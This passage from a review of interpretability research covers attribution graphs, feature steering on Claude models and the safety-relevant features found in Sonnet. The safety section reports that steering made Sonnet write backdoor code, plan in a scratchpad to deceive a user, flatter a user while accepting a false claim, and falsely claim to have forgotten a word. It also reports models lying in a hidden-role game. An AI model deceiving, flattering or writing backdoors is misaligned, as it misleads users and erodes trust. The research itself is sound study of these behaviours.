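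That isn't accurate enough to stand in for the real model, so the researchers correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They add the reconstruction errors back, fix the attention patterns at the values from the original run, and do the same for the rescaling of the residual stream. The corrected version reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt. The input to each feature is also now a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the errors. The contribution from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

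$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the rate at which the input to $t$ changes as $s$ becomes more active. The formula has the same form as the 2024 attribution, an activation multiplied by a slope. But the target can now be another feature instead of the final answer, and the result is exact for the corrected model because everything between the two features is linear.

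An attribution graph shows each contribution as an arrow. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the model's behavior. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which requires much the same steps as the end of the Bryant prompt. This time the graph included the connections between features. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin operated alongside this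 one.

The researchers tested the graph on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for naming a capital. In a more demanding test, they suppressed the Texas features and activated a group of California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". This swap, which had no equivalent in the Bryant experiment, shows that the model uses the state as a separate, replaceable step.

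Graphs can also show when a model performs a step in its computation. Before Claude Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible final words, such as "rabbit", were already active. Changing these features affected the final word only when the researchers made the change at the line break. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

Sonnet's addition feature appeared to represent addition as a whole, whereas Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths. It estimates the rough size of the sum on one path, works out the last digit on the other, and then combines them. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. Suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 did not fit this pattern exactly, because Haiku answered 91 and adding 6 and 6 would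 have given 92.

The arithmetic study also showed how easily people mislabel features. Based on ordinary text examples, the researchers had thought one feature represented "a sum ending in 5", when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They found the mistake by checking the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can check a feature for sadness or errors in code this completely.

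### How far the graphs can be trusted

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successful cases. Even these examples capture only a small part of what the model does.

Attention causes some of the failures. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, it can trace information from one token to another but cannot show why the model moved it. Suppose a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt". The graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not that an attention head located the name by attending to what had followed "Aunt" before. For multiple-choice questions, the graph omits the step in which the model identifies the correct answer.

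Reconstruction errors, which appear in the graphs as sources with no explanation of their own, can also hide the important step. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled spelling, nearly everything active on the scrambled words was error, so they couldn't find what had triggered the refusal. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even when the model's answer depends on one feature switching another off.

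A more basic concern is that the transcoder might reach the right activations by a different route from the original model. To test this, the researchers made the same small changes to the original model and its corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In a separate test on 20 prompts, they ablated features and found that the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted.

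Some of the agreement in such tests is automatic. With attention fixed, suppressing a feature almost has to reduce the input to the features it directly feeds, because the researchers calculated the link that way. Indirect effects, such as the change from Austin to Sacramento, are the informative results.

As in the Sonnet experiments, the researchers often needed exaggerated values. To change Haiku's answer, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activation instead of zero. They suspect that even when a feature plays the expected role, their experiments capture only part of the mechanism. One reason is that features can be narrower than their labels. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found that no feature for saying "during" was active on all of them.

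Interference also remains a problem. In the small model, many of the strongest positive connections joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens, so these connections probably have no effect in practice. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removes many of them, but it also hides cases where one feature prevents another from activating.

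### Circuit tracing by late 2026

Anthropic continued to work on these weaknesses. Its publication feed, relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, lists a July 2025 method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds them to the graphs. Small-scale studies of interference and unfaithful transcoders appeared within about a week of that method, and a tool for examining attention heads followed in May 2026.

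Other groups can now use the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a public library for making attribution graphs of models whose weights are available, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an independent library for training cross-layer transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to Gemma-3-4b-it, which accepts both images and text, though human experts still have to derive the final circuit from the graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to an image generator. Its transcoders, which make it possible to trace connections, reconstructed the MLP's output about as well as SAEs with the same number of active latents, or slightly better, in all six comparisons.

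A feature's connections to other features also turned out to matter for interpreting it. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues worried that a feature's effects might differ from what its activating text suggests, though they had seen no evidence of this. In May 2026, Anthropic described two transcoder features that both fire on the word "green" and directly promote similar output words. When the researchers asked a model for the color of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to red, while suppressing the other left the answer unchanged. The second feature's connections led mainly to features for the numerical color codes used in programming, and suppressing it did change the answer when the researchers asked about the code for green.

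The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group, trying to put the effective one first. A perfect score was 0, and random guessing would average 0.5. With only the text that activates each feature, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the words each feature promotes and its connections to later features improved the score to 0.355. The test was small, and deliberately difficult because the features looked alike, but it suggests that the text that activates a feature can be a poor guide to which of several similar features will change an answer.

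By then, complete circuits were no longer the main goal at two leading laboratories. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the past year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team had long focused mainly on understanding models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and working out how these interact. The team now gives more weight to research likely to affect safety work within 18 months, and to studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

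## Golden Gate Claude and the reliability of steering

Steering might also let developers adjust a model without retraining it or writing instructions for it, provided that a feature controls the behavior they want to change. Later tests found this much harder than Anthropic's public demonstration had made it look.

### The bridge demonstration

When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. On 23 May 2024, two days after the paper came out, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Sonnet with this feature turned up.

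Golden Gate Claude mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in most of its replies, whether or not it was relevant. When someone asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) asked the model for names for a pet pelican. The first suggestion was "Golden Gate", to match the bird's orange color and "beautiful suspension cables". He also asked for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels. The ingredients included a box of bricks from the bridge and a gallon of seawater, and one step was to wipe away any fog before pouring on the chocolate.

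Anthropic stressed that it had not told the model to play a part or trained it on extra data. It called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The description fits the method, which changes the vector along one known direction, but the pretzel recipe shows that the effects were far from surgical. Anthropic had warned users not to expect reasonable responses. It did not say how far it had turned up the feature, so the public version may not have used the paper's setting of ten times the maximum.

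The demonstration is good evidence that the feature's label is right, at least at high activations, but weak evidence that steering is useful, because it involved one feature at one strength and nobody scored the replies. Templeton and colleagues wanted to show that features have the effects their labels suggest, not to build a better steering method, and they had not rigorously compared features with other ways of steering.

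### Features against vectors from a few examples

The older steering methods don't need a dictionary. A researcher collects some text that involves a concept and some similar text that does not, records the model's activations on both, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{with}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{without}}$$

Adding a multiple of $\mathbf{v}$ to the activations pushes the model toward the concept. Templeton and colleagues tried this method in seven cases where feature steering had worked. They built each vector from only one or two examples, mostly the same ones they had used to find the feature. They adjusted the multiple by hand, lowering it when Sonnet produced nonsense and raising it when nothing happened.

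The vector worked about as well as the feature for gender bias and agreement. In the other five cases (secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine), only the feature steered Sonnet usefully. The team also looked at the text that most strongly matched some of these vectors, but could not interpret any of those vectors.

The comparison favored features because the team chose only cases in which feature steering had already succeeded. The older method also had only one pair of texts to work from. Two texts differ in many ways besides the concept of interest, and all of those differences end up in the steering vector. As an invented example, suppose the concept contributes a vector of length 20 and the other differences contribute an unrelated vector of length 100. The steering vector then has a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 with the concept's direction.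 Averaging over 100 pairs would shrink the unrelated part to about 10 and raise the similarity to about 0.9, if the pairs differ in independent ways.

Templeton and colleagues gave much the same warning. In most applications a researcher could collect more examples, and they wrote that other methods might then work as well as features or better. They expected features to be valuable mainly because a dictionary can reveal concepts that nobody had thought to look for. Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, but afterwards a researcher can usually find a feature with one or a few prompts, whereas the older method may need a new dataset for every concept.

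### How much steering a model tolerates

Anthropic's quantitative follow-up study of Sonnet, *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024), covers 29 features from the largest dictionary, most of them related to social bias or politics. The researchers varied a "steering factor" over nine values between −20 and 20. To see whether steering made Sonnet less capable, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research.

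Accuracy was highest at steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that this "sweet spot" was much the same for all 29 features. They estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question, so they could have missed small losses. Multiple-choice tests are also a poor measure of the quality of longer replies.

An example in the *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) gives a better sense of what happens to the writing. The team asked Sonnet to complete a sentence beginning "I asked the nurse a question, and" while it turned up a feature for awareness of gender bias:

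- At factor 0, Sonnet offered several completions, some with "he" and some with "she".
- At factor 5, it wrote that "she answered politely" and then discussed why people often assume that nurses are women.
- At factor 12, it forgot about the nurse and rambled about women in elementary school teaching.

A factor of 5 may mean five times a feature's maximum activation, the unit in the original paper. Anthropic never defines the factor, but it refers readers to that paper for details of the method, which suggests the same unit. If so, the bridge feature at ten times its maximum was well outside the sweet spot, which would fit the pretzel recipe. The shared sweet spot is slight evidence against this reading, because a given multiple of the maximum is a larger change for some features than for others, and we would expect larger changes to do more damage.

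The two publications also describe the method differently, with the October study adding a constant and the paper clamping the feature to a fixed value. The results differ whenever the feature is already active, so the factors and the multiples may not be interchangeable even if the unit is the same.

A safe range is only useful if steering within it is strong enough for the task. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues tested this with a defense against harmful requests in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*. They used a single prompt to find refusal features in two small open models, Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Clamping these features made the models refuse many more unsafe requests, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The models refused more often at higher clamp values.

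The models also got worse at factual recall and reasoning as the clamp value rose. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark responses, so steering must have made the answers themselves worse. They describe the degradation as catastrophic.

Anthropic's 29 features included one for refusal, and steering it at factors between −5 and 5 did little damage to Sonnet's test scores. The two results may not conflict, because Anthropic didn't test whether its refusal feature would stop harmful requests at those settings. Steering that is weak enough to preserve test scores may also be too weak to stop those requests. Sonnet may also tolerate steering better than small models do. Both teams suggest conditional steering as a next step. O'Brien and colleagues would not steer the model on harmless inputs, and Anthropic proposes changing one feature only when another is active.

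The usable range was even narrower in an attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The experimenter used the Eiffel Tower instead of the bridge and found one clear feature for it at layer 15 of 32. The feature's highest recorded activation was 4.77. Anthropic's example suggested steering at about 25 to 50, but values above 20 almost always produced gibberish.

The best strength was about twice the feature's maximum, but it varied with the prompt. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, but it left the tower out when asked for business ideas. At 11, it included the tower in its business ideas but answered "Who are you?" with repetitive nonsense.

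A feature's maximum may be a poor unit for comparing models. In Llama, twice the maximum was about half the length of a typical activation vector at that layer. If the right steering strength for Sonnet were also about half the length of a typical vector, ten times the bridge feature's maximum would equal that half, so the maximum itself would be only about 5% of the vector's length. This is plausible, because Sonnet's dictionaries use an average of up to 300 latents per token and each one may contribute only a little. Anthropic has not published the numbers needed to check this.

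### Effects on other topics

Even within the sweet spot, steering affected answers that had little to do with the feature's label. Anthropic measured social bias with BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes about nine characteristics, such as age, religion and disability. Moving the gender bias awareness feature from −5 to 5 raised Sonnet's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily fire on text about age bias.

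Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's measured gender bias, though someone might have turned it up to reduce that bias. A feature's label describes the topic of the text on which it fires, not whether turning it up will make the model more careful about the topic or only more preoccupied with it. In the nurse example, Sonnet used both "he" and "she" without steering, but at factor 5 it chose "she" and then explained the stereotype. Anthropic suggests that the steered model may overemphasize gender bias in its replies, which the test then scores as more biased.

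The researchers found larger effects on political questions. They gave Sonnet multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration and counted how often it chose the answer opposed to each. These are the changes they report as the factor rose from −5 to 5, in percentage points:

| Feature | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | +50 | +21.6 |
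| Left-wing political ideologies | −47 | −25 |
| Political neutrality and independence | +18 | +24 |
| Immigrants taking jobs from native workers | not reported | +3.9 |

The anti-abortion feature therefore changed the immigration answers more than five times as much as the immigration feature did. Anthropic suggests that the concepts may be correlated inside the model. The two opinions often go together in American politics, and so presumably in the training text, which could explain such a correlation. The immigration feature is also narrower than its name suggests. According to Durmus and colleagues, it fires on the idea that foreigners take jobs from native workers, which is one of many reasons to oppose immigration.

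Such surprises can be expected more generally because a label describes the text on which a latent fires, while steering adds the latent's decoder direction. The training loss does not measure whether adding this direction changes the model's answers as a person would predict from the label. Anthropic similarly concluded that the contexts in which a feature fires need not correspond to the behavior it produces, and that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

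Two features about balance gave the most encouraging results. Turning up either "neutrality and impartiality" or "multiple perspectives and balance" tended to reduce bias on all nine characteristics. At factor 5, the multiple perspectives feature lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, but the overall score by only about 3%. Accuracy on BBQ held steady with this feature but declined slightly with the neutrality feature.

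The political neutrality feature is harder to judge. It raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic reads as neutrality on the issue. But a model that picked answers at random because it no longer understood the questions would also score about 50% if each question had two options. The MMLU results make complete confusion unlikely at these settings, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether the model was balanced or indifferent.

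Prompting had side effects as well. Durmus and colleagues wrote five prompts about each topic, ranging from strong support to strong opposition, and measured their effects on both sets of questions. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of answers opposed to abortion or immigration:

| Topic of the prompts | Answers on the same topic | Answers on the other topic |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 12.8% to 83.0% | 16.3% to 51.5% |
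| Immigration | 4.3% to 55.2% | 29.6% to 51.9% |

Abortion prompts moved answers about abortion across a range of 70 points and answers about immigration across 35, half as much. For immigration prompts, the range on abortion was 44% as wide as the range on immigration. The anti-abortion feature's side effect was 43% of its main effect, so by this rough measure it was about as specific as a prompt. The immigration feature did much worse because it hardly changed answers about immigration.

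Prompting was sometimes unpredictable too. Telling Sonnet that it was strongly against abortion produced fewer anti-abortion answers (68%) than telling it that it was generally against abortion (83%). Durmus and colleagues concluded that neither steering nor prompting was clearly better and that the choice probably depends on the use.

Some of the side effects may come from Anthropic's steering method, which changed the activations on the whole prompt, including the person's question. Sonnet may therefore have misread the question. The researchers thought steering only the reply might give cleaner results. They also suspected a larger dictionary could have more specific features, but they didn't test one. The experiments covered only 29 features out of millions, so it isn't known how typical these effects are.

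### Steering compared with prompting and finetuning

Anthropic's comparison with prompting covered only two political topics. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a large benchmark that compares steering methods directly. Besides SAEs and prompting, it covers finetuning, supervised steering vectors and several other techniques that act on a model's internal representations. It uses SAEs from Gemma Scope on models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

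Each method has to make the model work a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then rates every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three criteria: whether it includes the concept ($c$), follows the instruction ($i$) and reads fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

If any of the three ratings is 0, the score is 0. A model therefore can't score well by ignoring the concept and writing a good answer, or by repeating the concept endlessly. Golden Gate Claude's pretzel recipe would presumably get full marks for including the bridge but a poor rating for following the instruction.

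Prompting scored about 0.9 out of 2, while steering with SAEs scored about 0.2, making it one of the least effective methods. Wu and colleagues concluded that steering through internal representations was still far behind simple prompting and finetuning. Later critics of the benchmark pointed out that companies train chat models to follow instructions, which gives prompting an advantage. But a developer who wants to control a model can usually write a prompt, so this is still the comparison that matters in practice.

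The Eiffel Tower experiment used the same three criteria and had the advantage of steering with a single, carefully chosen feature. Across 400 instructions, the steered Llama averaged 1.03 for including the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Its overall score averaged 0.44, compared with 1.67 for the unsteered model when it was prompted to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response.

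If every reply had received the average rating on each of the three criteria, the overall score would have been 1.0 rather than 0.44. The gap implies that many replies failed completely on at least one criterion, which fits the finding that the right steering strength varied from prompt to prompt.

Clamping the feature instead of adding a constant made the model mention the tower more often without making its writing worse. This may be because the feature is already active once the model has started writing about the tower, so adding a constant pushes it even higher. But AxBench found that clamping worked less well than adding, so the better choice may depend on the model or concept. Making the sampling less random and penalizing repeated words improved fluency.

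The experimenter found 19 Eiffel Tower features across the available layers and tuned the strengths of eight of them together, but the result was only marginally better than steering one. This is surprising if, as Templeton and colleagues suspected, a single feature needs extreme values because it has to make up for related ones. The eight features may have been redundant, or the search may have missed the best combination because the scores were noisy.

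The low scores in AxBench might reflect badly labeled features as much as a weakness of SAEs. Wu and colleagues took their features and labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this possibility with a different way of assigning labels:

1. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, where users had tagged each post with its topics.
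2. For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity on a post predicted the tag. A good match had to fire on posts with the tag and stay mostly silent on others.
3. They dropped rare tags and features with little apparent influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs.
4. They steered with each feature at 20 different strengths, using 20 instructions per strength, and scored the replies as AxBench does.

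With labels from several of the forums, SAE steering scored about as high as AxBench reported for LoRA, a common finetuning method that trains a small set of added weights. Prompting still did better overall, but the gap mostly closed when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at whether the replies included the concept. Steering's remaining disadvantage must therefore lie mainly in fluency and following instructions, which also suffered in the Llama experiment.

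Tuning the strengths does not seem to explain the improvement, because Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, and these scored about as poorly as in AxBench. Filtering features by their influence on the output does not seem to explain it either, since leaving out this step made only a modest difference. Even features selected only for how well they predicted a tag usually had the expected effect when steered. These results are more encouraging for feature labels than Anthropic's political results were, though topics such as baseball are probably easier to steer toward than opinions.

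The match with LoRA is less impressive than it sounds because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench rather than retraining LoRA on their own, simpler concepts. Prompting scored higher on these concepts than on AxBench's, so LoRA might well have improved too. Choosing the 50 best pairs shows what well-understood features can do, but it doesn't help someone who needs to steer toward a concept with no good feature in the dictionary.

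The automatic judge adds some uncertainty to all of these scores. Jørgensen and Hansen found that it gave some replies a 0 for including the target concept, although the replies were closely related to the concept or fully matched it. A small trial with Danish students suggested that people would rate some replies higher than the judge did, but it found no clear evidence that the judge favored one method over another.

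Jørgensen and Hansen do not recommend feature steering for products. They describe it as "*controlled damage*" to the model, which makes it less useful in production than a prompt. They see more value in it for research, where it can confirm that a label describes what a feature does in the model and not just a quirk of the text used to interpret it.

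## The safety-relevant features and what was claimed for them

Anthropic built the dictionaries partly in the hope of making models safer, for example by detecting when a model is deceiving someone. Templeton and colleagues therefore searched them for features related to ways an AI system might cause harm. An appendix to the paper lists 90 such features, 22 from the smallest dictionary and 68 from the largest, with short descriptions written mostly by Claude.

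### Searching among millions of features

The team usually started with a single prompt about a concept and looked at which features were most active on particular tokens. Automatically generated labels made this much faster, because researchers could see at a glance roughly what each feature responded to.

The most active features on a prompt often respond to its punctuation, its syntax or a particular word. The researchers filtered these out by using sets of prompts. They kept only features that were active on every prompt about a given concept, and often dropped any that were also active on "negative" prompts without it. They sometimes had Claude write the prompts, such as various stories about AIs pretending to be good.

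A rough calculation shows why combining prompts works so well. On average, at most 300 of the smallest dictionary's 1,048,576 latents are active on a token. If latents fired at random, two tokens would share fewer than 0.1 of them on average ($300 \times 300 / 1{,}048{,}576 \approx 0.09$). Latents that are active on several prompts therefore usually reflect something the prompts have in common. The negative prompts matter because the prompts may only have in common that they are all questions.

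Negative prompts were especially important for images, because some features fire on pictures of almost anything. After the team excluded features active on a picture of Taylor Swift, the top feature for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge was the bridge feature. The next two were for places and phone numbers in San Francisco.

To find one feature, the researchers instead trained a simple classifier on feature activations to tell secure programs from vulnerable ones, then looked for the features that best separated the two. They found others by checking the nearest neighbors of features they already knew.

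Finally, the researchers ranked features by attribution, an estimate of how much each feature contributes to the model's choice between two possible next words. When someone asked Sonnet how to make an illegal drug, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" was a general harm feature, which fires on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse.

Attribution starts from something Sonnet does, in this case refusing, while the other methods start from a topic. A feature found by topic, such as one that responds to text about lying, may not be active when Sonnet itself writes something false.

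### What the search found

Besides the code error feature, the team found one feature for security vulnerabilities and another for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system. The vulnerability feature also fires on images of people getting past security measures, and the backdoor feature also fires on images of hidden cameras and of jewelry with a USB drive inside.

With the vulnerability feature set to five times its maximum, Sonnet wrote a short C program that allocated one byte too few for the text it copied and never freed that memory. Without steering, it got both right. Turning up the backdoor feature made Sonnet write a backdoor, with helpful comments and variable names like "socket_backdoor". Someone trying to deceive a user would be unlikely to label the backdoor, so the feature may have changed the subject of the code without making Sonnet more secretive.

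Many of the bias features appear only in the appendix because the text that activates them is so offensive. When the researchers clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, Sonnet alternated between writing racist abuse and condemning itself for it. They found this unnerving and thought it suggested "an internal conflict of sorts". Mowshowitz (2024), in *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, had not predicted the result but thought it made sense given Sonnet's finetuning, which presumably pushed it to object to the slurs that steering produced. Templeton and colleagues note that the experiment doesn't mean Sonnet would write such things in normal use.

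The features related to deception and power-seeking have the most alarming names, but the text that activates them is often mundane:

- **Treacherous turns** fires on companies that bring in ads once they dominate a market, and on prosecutors who go back on their word after a confession.
- **Biding time and hiding strength** fires on characters who wait years for revenge.
- **Influence and manipulation** fires on advice about winning over a boss.
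- **Secrecy** fires on black-ops missions, secret court orders and anonymous donations.
- **Self-improving AI** fires on online arguments about machines that build better machines.

In AI safety, a "treacherous turn" means that an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. The appendix describes the feature with that label as people exposing their true goals after a triggering event, which fits the examples better. Researchers usually use "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it, but the five features under that heading in the appendix are about things like spying on people and suddenly feeling uneasy.

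Some of these features still have worrying effects. When the secrecy feature was set to five times its maximum activation, Sonnet planned to lie to the user and keep a secret, writing the plan in a scratchpad where it could reason before replying.

The features for dangerous content include one for scam emails and one for biological weapons. At least three others in the largest dictionary also have labels about biological weapons or bioterrorism, so monitoring or suppressing only one could miss much of the topic. Clamping could also make Sonnet comply with requests it normally refuses, although Anthropic's users cannot alter its activations this way.

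### The sycophantic praise feature

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they believe or want to hear instead of the truth. The team found three related features in Sonnet: one for expressions of empathy such as "yeah, me too", one for sarcastic praise and one for sycophantic praise. The sycophantic praise feature is number 847,723 in the smallest dictionary, though one figure misprints it as 844,723. It fires on lines such as "Your wisdom is unquestionable" and on a toast to the "honest, greatest, and most popular Emperor Nero".

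To test the feature, the researchers gave Sonnet a message from a user who claimed to have come up with a new saying, "Stop and smell the roses". Sonnet normally replied that the saying dated back to at least the 1800s and politely explained what it meant. When the researchers set the feature to five times its maximum, Sonnet called the user "an unmatched genius" and predicted that the saying would be remembered as one of the greatest ever spoken.

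Steering changed the tone of the reply, and Sonnet also stopped correcting the user and accepted the false claim. This suggests that the feature affects which facts Sonnet mentions as well as how warmly it writes. But a model can be sycophantic without flattery, for example by agreeing with a user's mistaken view of a medical question. The experiment doesn't show whether the feature is active in such cases, or whether turning it down would make Sonnet more willing to disagree.

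In its public announcement of the work, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), Anthropic similarly wrote that the feature's existence means Claude could be sycophantic, not that it will be.

### Asking Sonnet to forget a word

The paper's main case study of deception uses a harmless falsehood. The researchers gave Sonnet a word and asked the model to forget it. Sonnet said it had, but a transformer can't do this because the word remains in the text it processes for every reply.

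The researchers then looked at the features active just before this reply and found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they clamped it at that point to twice its maximum, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not actually forget information. Clamping a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer.

In the steered replies, Sonnet still had access to the word and could explain why it had not forgotten it, so its original claim is unlikely to have come from ignorance. The case also shows an advantage of dictionaries over methods that look for one chosen concept, which is that they can turn up relevant features nobody thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues write that they might not have predicted the role of a feature for internal conflict.

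It is less clear whether the original reply was a lie. Lying usually means saying something you believe is false to make someone else believe it. Mowshowitz at first found it strange to call the reply dishonest, since playing along seemed a reasonable response to the request. People often play along when told "forget I said that". He changed his mind after the commentator Davidad pointed out that the reply was plainly dishonest, but he still described it as dishonesty in the sense of playing a social game. The experiment can't settle this, because it doesn't show what Sonnet expected the user to believe.

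This also doesn't make the conflict feature a lie detector. The text that activates it includes someone torn over an arbitration clause and someone with mixed feelings about a lawsuit involving Apple. Its neighbors include features for relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances and the phrase "catch-22". All of this is consistent with an honest person facing a hard choice. The paper doesn't report how often the feature is active when Sonnet tells the truth or how often it is inactive when Sonnet says something false, and researchers would need both rates to use it as a detector.

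The steering result has a similar gap, because the researchers do not report clamping unrelated features to the same strength for comparison. Hundreds of features may have been active before the reply, and they picked one whose label seemed relevant. If Sonnet was already close to admitting the truth, many different changes might have made it do so. A feature for honesty had the same effect, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

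Later work on other models gives reasons for caution. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had 38 models play a game in which the player with a hidden role can win by lying about it. Every model lied at least once. The researchers then examined some of the lies with Gemma Scope and found that most features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive, although one for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. Llama 3.3 70B kept lying whether they turned deception-related features fully down or fully up, although the same steering tool did stop it from mentioning bananas.

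These results are preliminary, with 2 to 30 trials per model. Automated systems labeled the features, so the right ones may exist under other names. The game is also ambiguous in the same way as the forgetting case, because players in a hidden-role game expect each other to lie. Still, the results show that a feature's label can be a poor guide to whether the feature will be active when a model deceives someone.

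Researchers who already have examples of deception may not need a dictionary to detect more of it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared classifiers that used the raw activations of Gemma 2 27B with ones that used SAE features from the same layer. On most datasets the SAE features did about as well or slightly worse, but they improved some scores in tests where signals of deception overlapped with other safety-related signals.

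### What is active when people ask Sonnet about itself

The SAEs' training text contained no conversations in the format people use with Claude, but several features fire on a wide range of such conversations. Most relate to dialogue or chatbots. One feature fires especially reliably on these conversations, and it also responds to named speakers in interviews and scripts and to the idea of an assistant. The researchers speculate that it plays an important role in Sonnet's assistant persona.

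To test this, they clamped the feature to −2 times its maximum and asked Sonnet who it was. Sonnet normally answered that it was an AI created by Anthropic and described what it could do. The steered version answered, "I am a person who is here to help you." This is evidence that the feature affects Sonnet's persona, but a negative setting does more than switch the feature off, so the result doesn't show that Sonnet would claim to be human if the feature were merely inactive.

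The team also asked Sonnet four questions about itself: what it is like to be Sonnet, what is going on in its head, how it is doing and how it feels. They then listed the most active features, leaving out any that were also active when someone asked about the weather. The list includes features for:

- people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it
- ghosts, souls and angels
- androids and other artificial beings
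- AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity
- being trapped or confined
- fictional characters who realize that they are fictional
- employees in service jobs
- statements that machines lack consciousness or emotions

Templeton and colleagues concluded that Sonnet's representation of its own persona draws on common clichés about AI and is heavily anthropomorphized. They cautioned that an active feature for dangerous AI does not imply that Sonnet has malicious goals, and that active features for consciousness do not imply that it is conscious. Sonnet might use a feature for emotions to say that it has no emotions, or a feature for harmful AI to explain that its training is meant to make it harmless.

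The list offers some support for these innocent explanations, since it includes the feature for statements that machines lack human qualities and another for negation. The choice of questions may also explain some of the list. "How are you doing?" would probably bring to mind a polite "I'm fine" whoever was being asked. Comparing against a question about the weather removes features that fire on any conversation, but not those that fire on any question about feelings, so putting the same questions to a human character would have been a better comparison.

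### What the paper claimed about safety

Templeton and colleagues said that many of the safety-relevant features seemed plausibly useful for safety, but that their work did not show any of them to be useful. They also said that the mere existence of the features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are.

The researchers reasoned that people already knew models could behave in these ways, particularly after a jailbreak. A wide range of training text will also include many stories about betrayal, flattery and killer robots. Mowshowitz went further and argued that such features must exist, because a model that couldn't represent deception would be bad at predicting what people write. The researchers thought it was interesting that they could find these features at scale and intervene on them. They thought a satisfactory analysis would probably also need to explain the circuits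 the features take part in.

In its announcement, Anthropic was more hopeful but made much the same distinction. It suggested that developers might use features to monitor models for deception, steer them away from bias or remove dangerous subject matter, but said researchers still had to show that the features could improve safety. It added that the work had not given Sonnet any new capabilities.

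Anthropic's announcement made a bolder claim about the features themselves, calling them "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world because steering them changed Sonnet's behavior as expected. In the abstract of the paper's 2026 version, the team says it lacked rigorous methods for evaluating whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. The more cautious statement fits the evidence better, since steering alone doesn't show how Sonnet normally produces its output.

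### Two reasons for optimism

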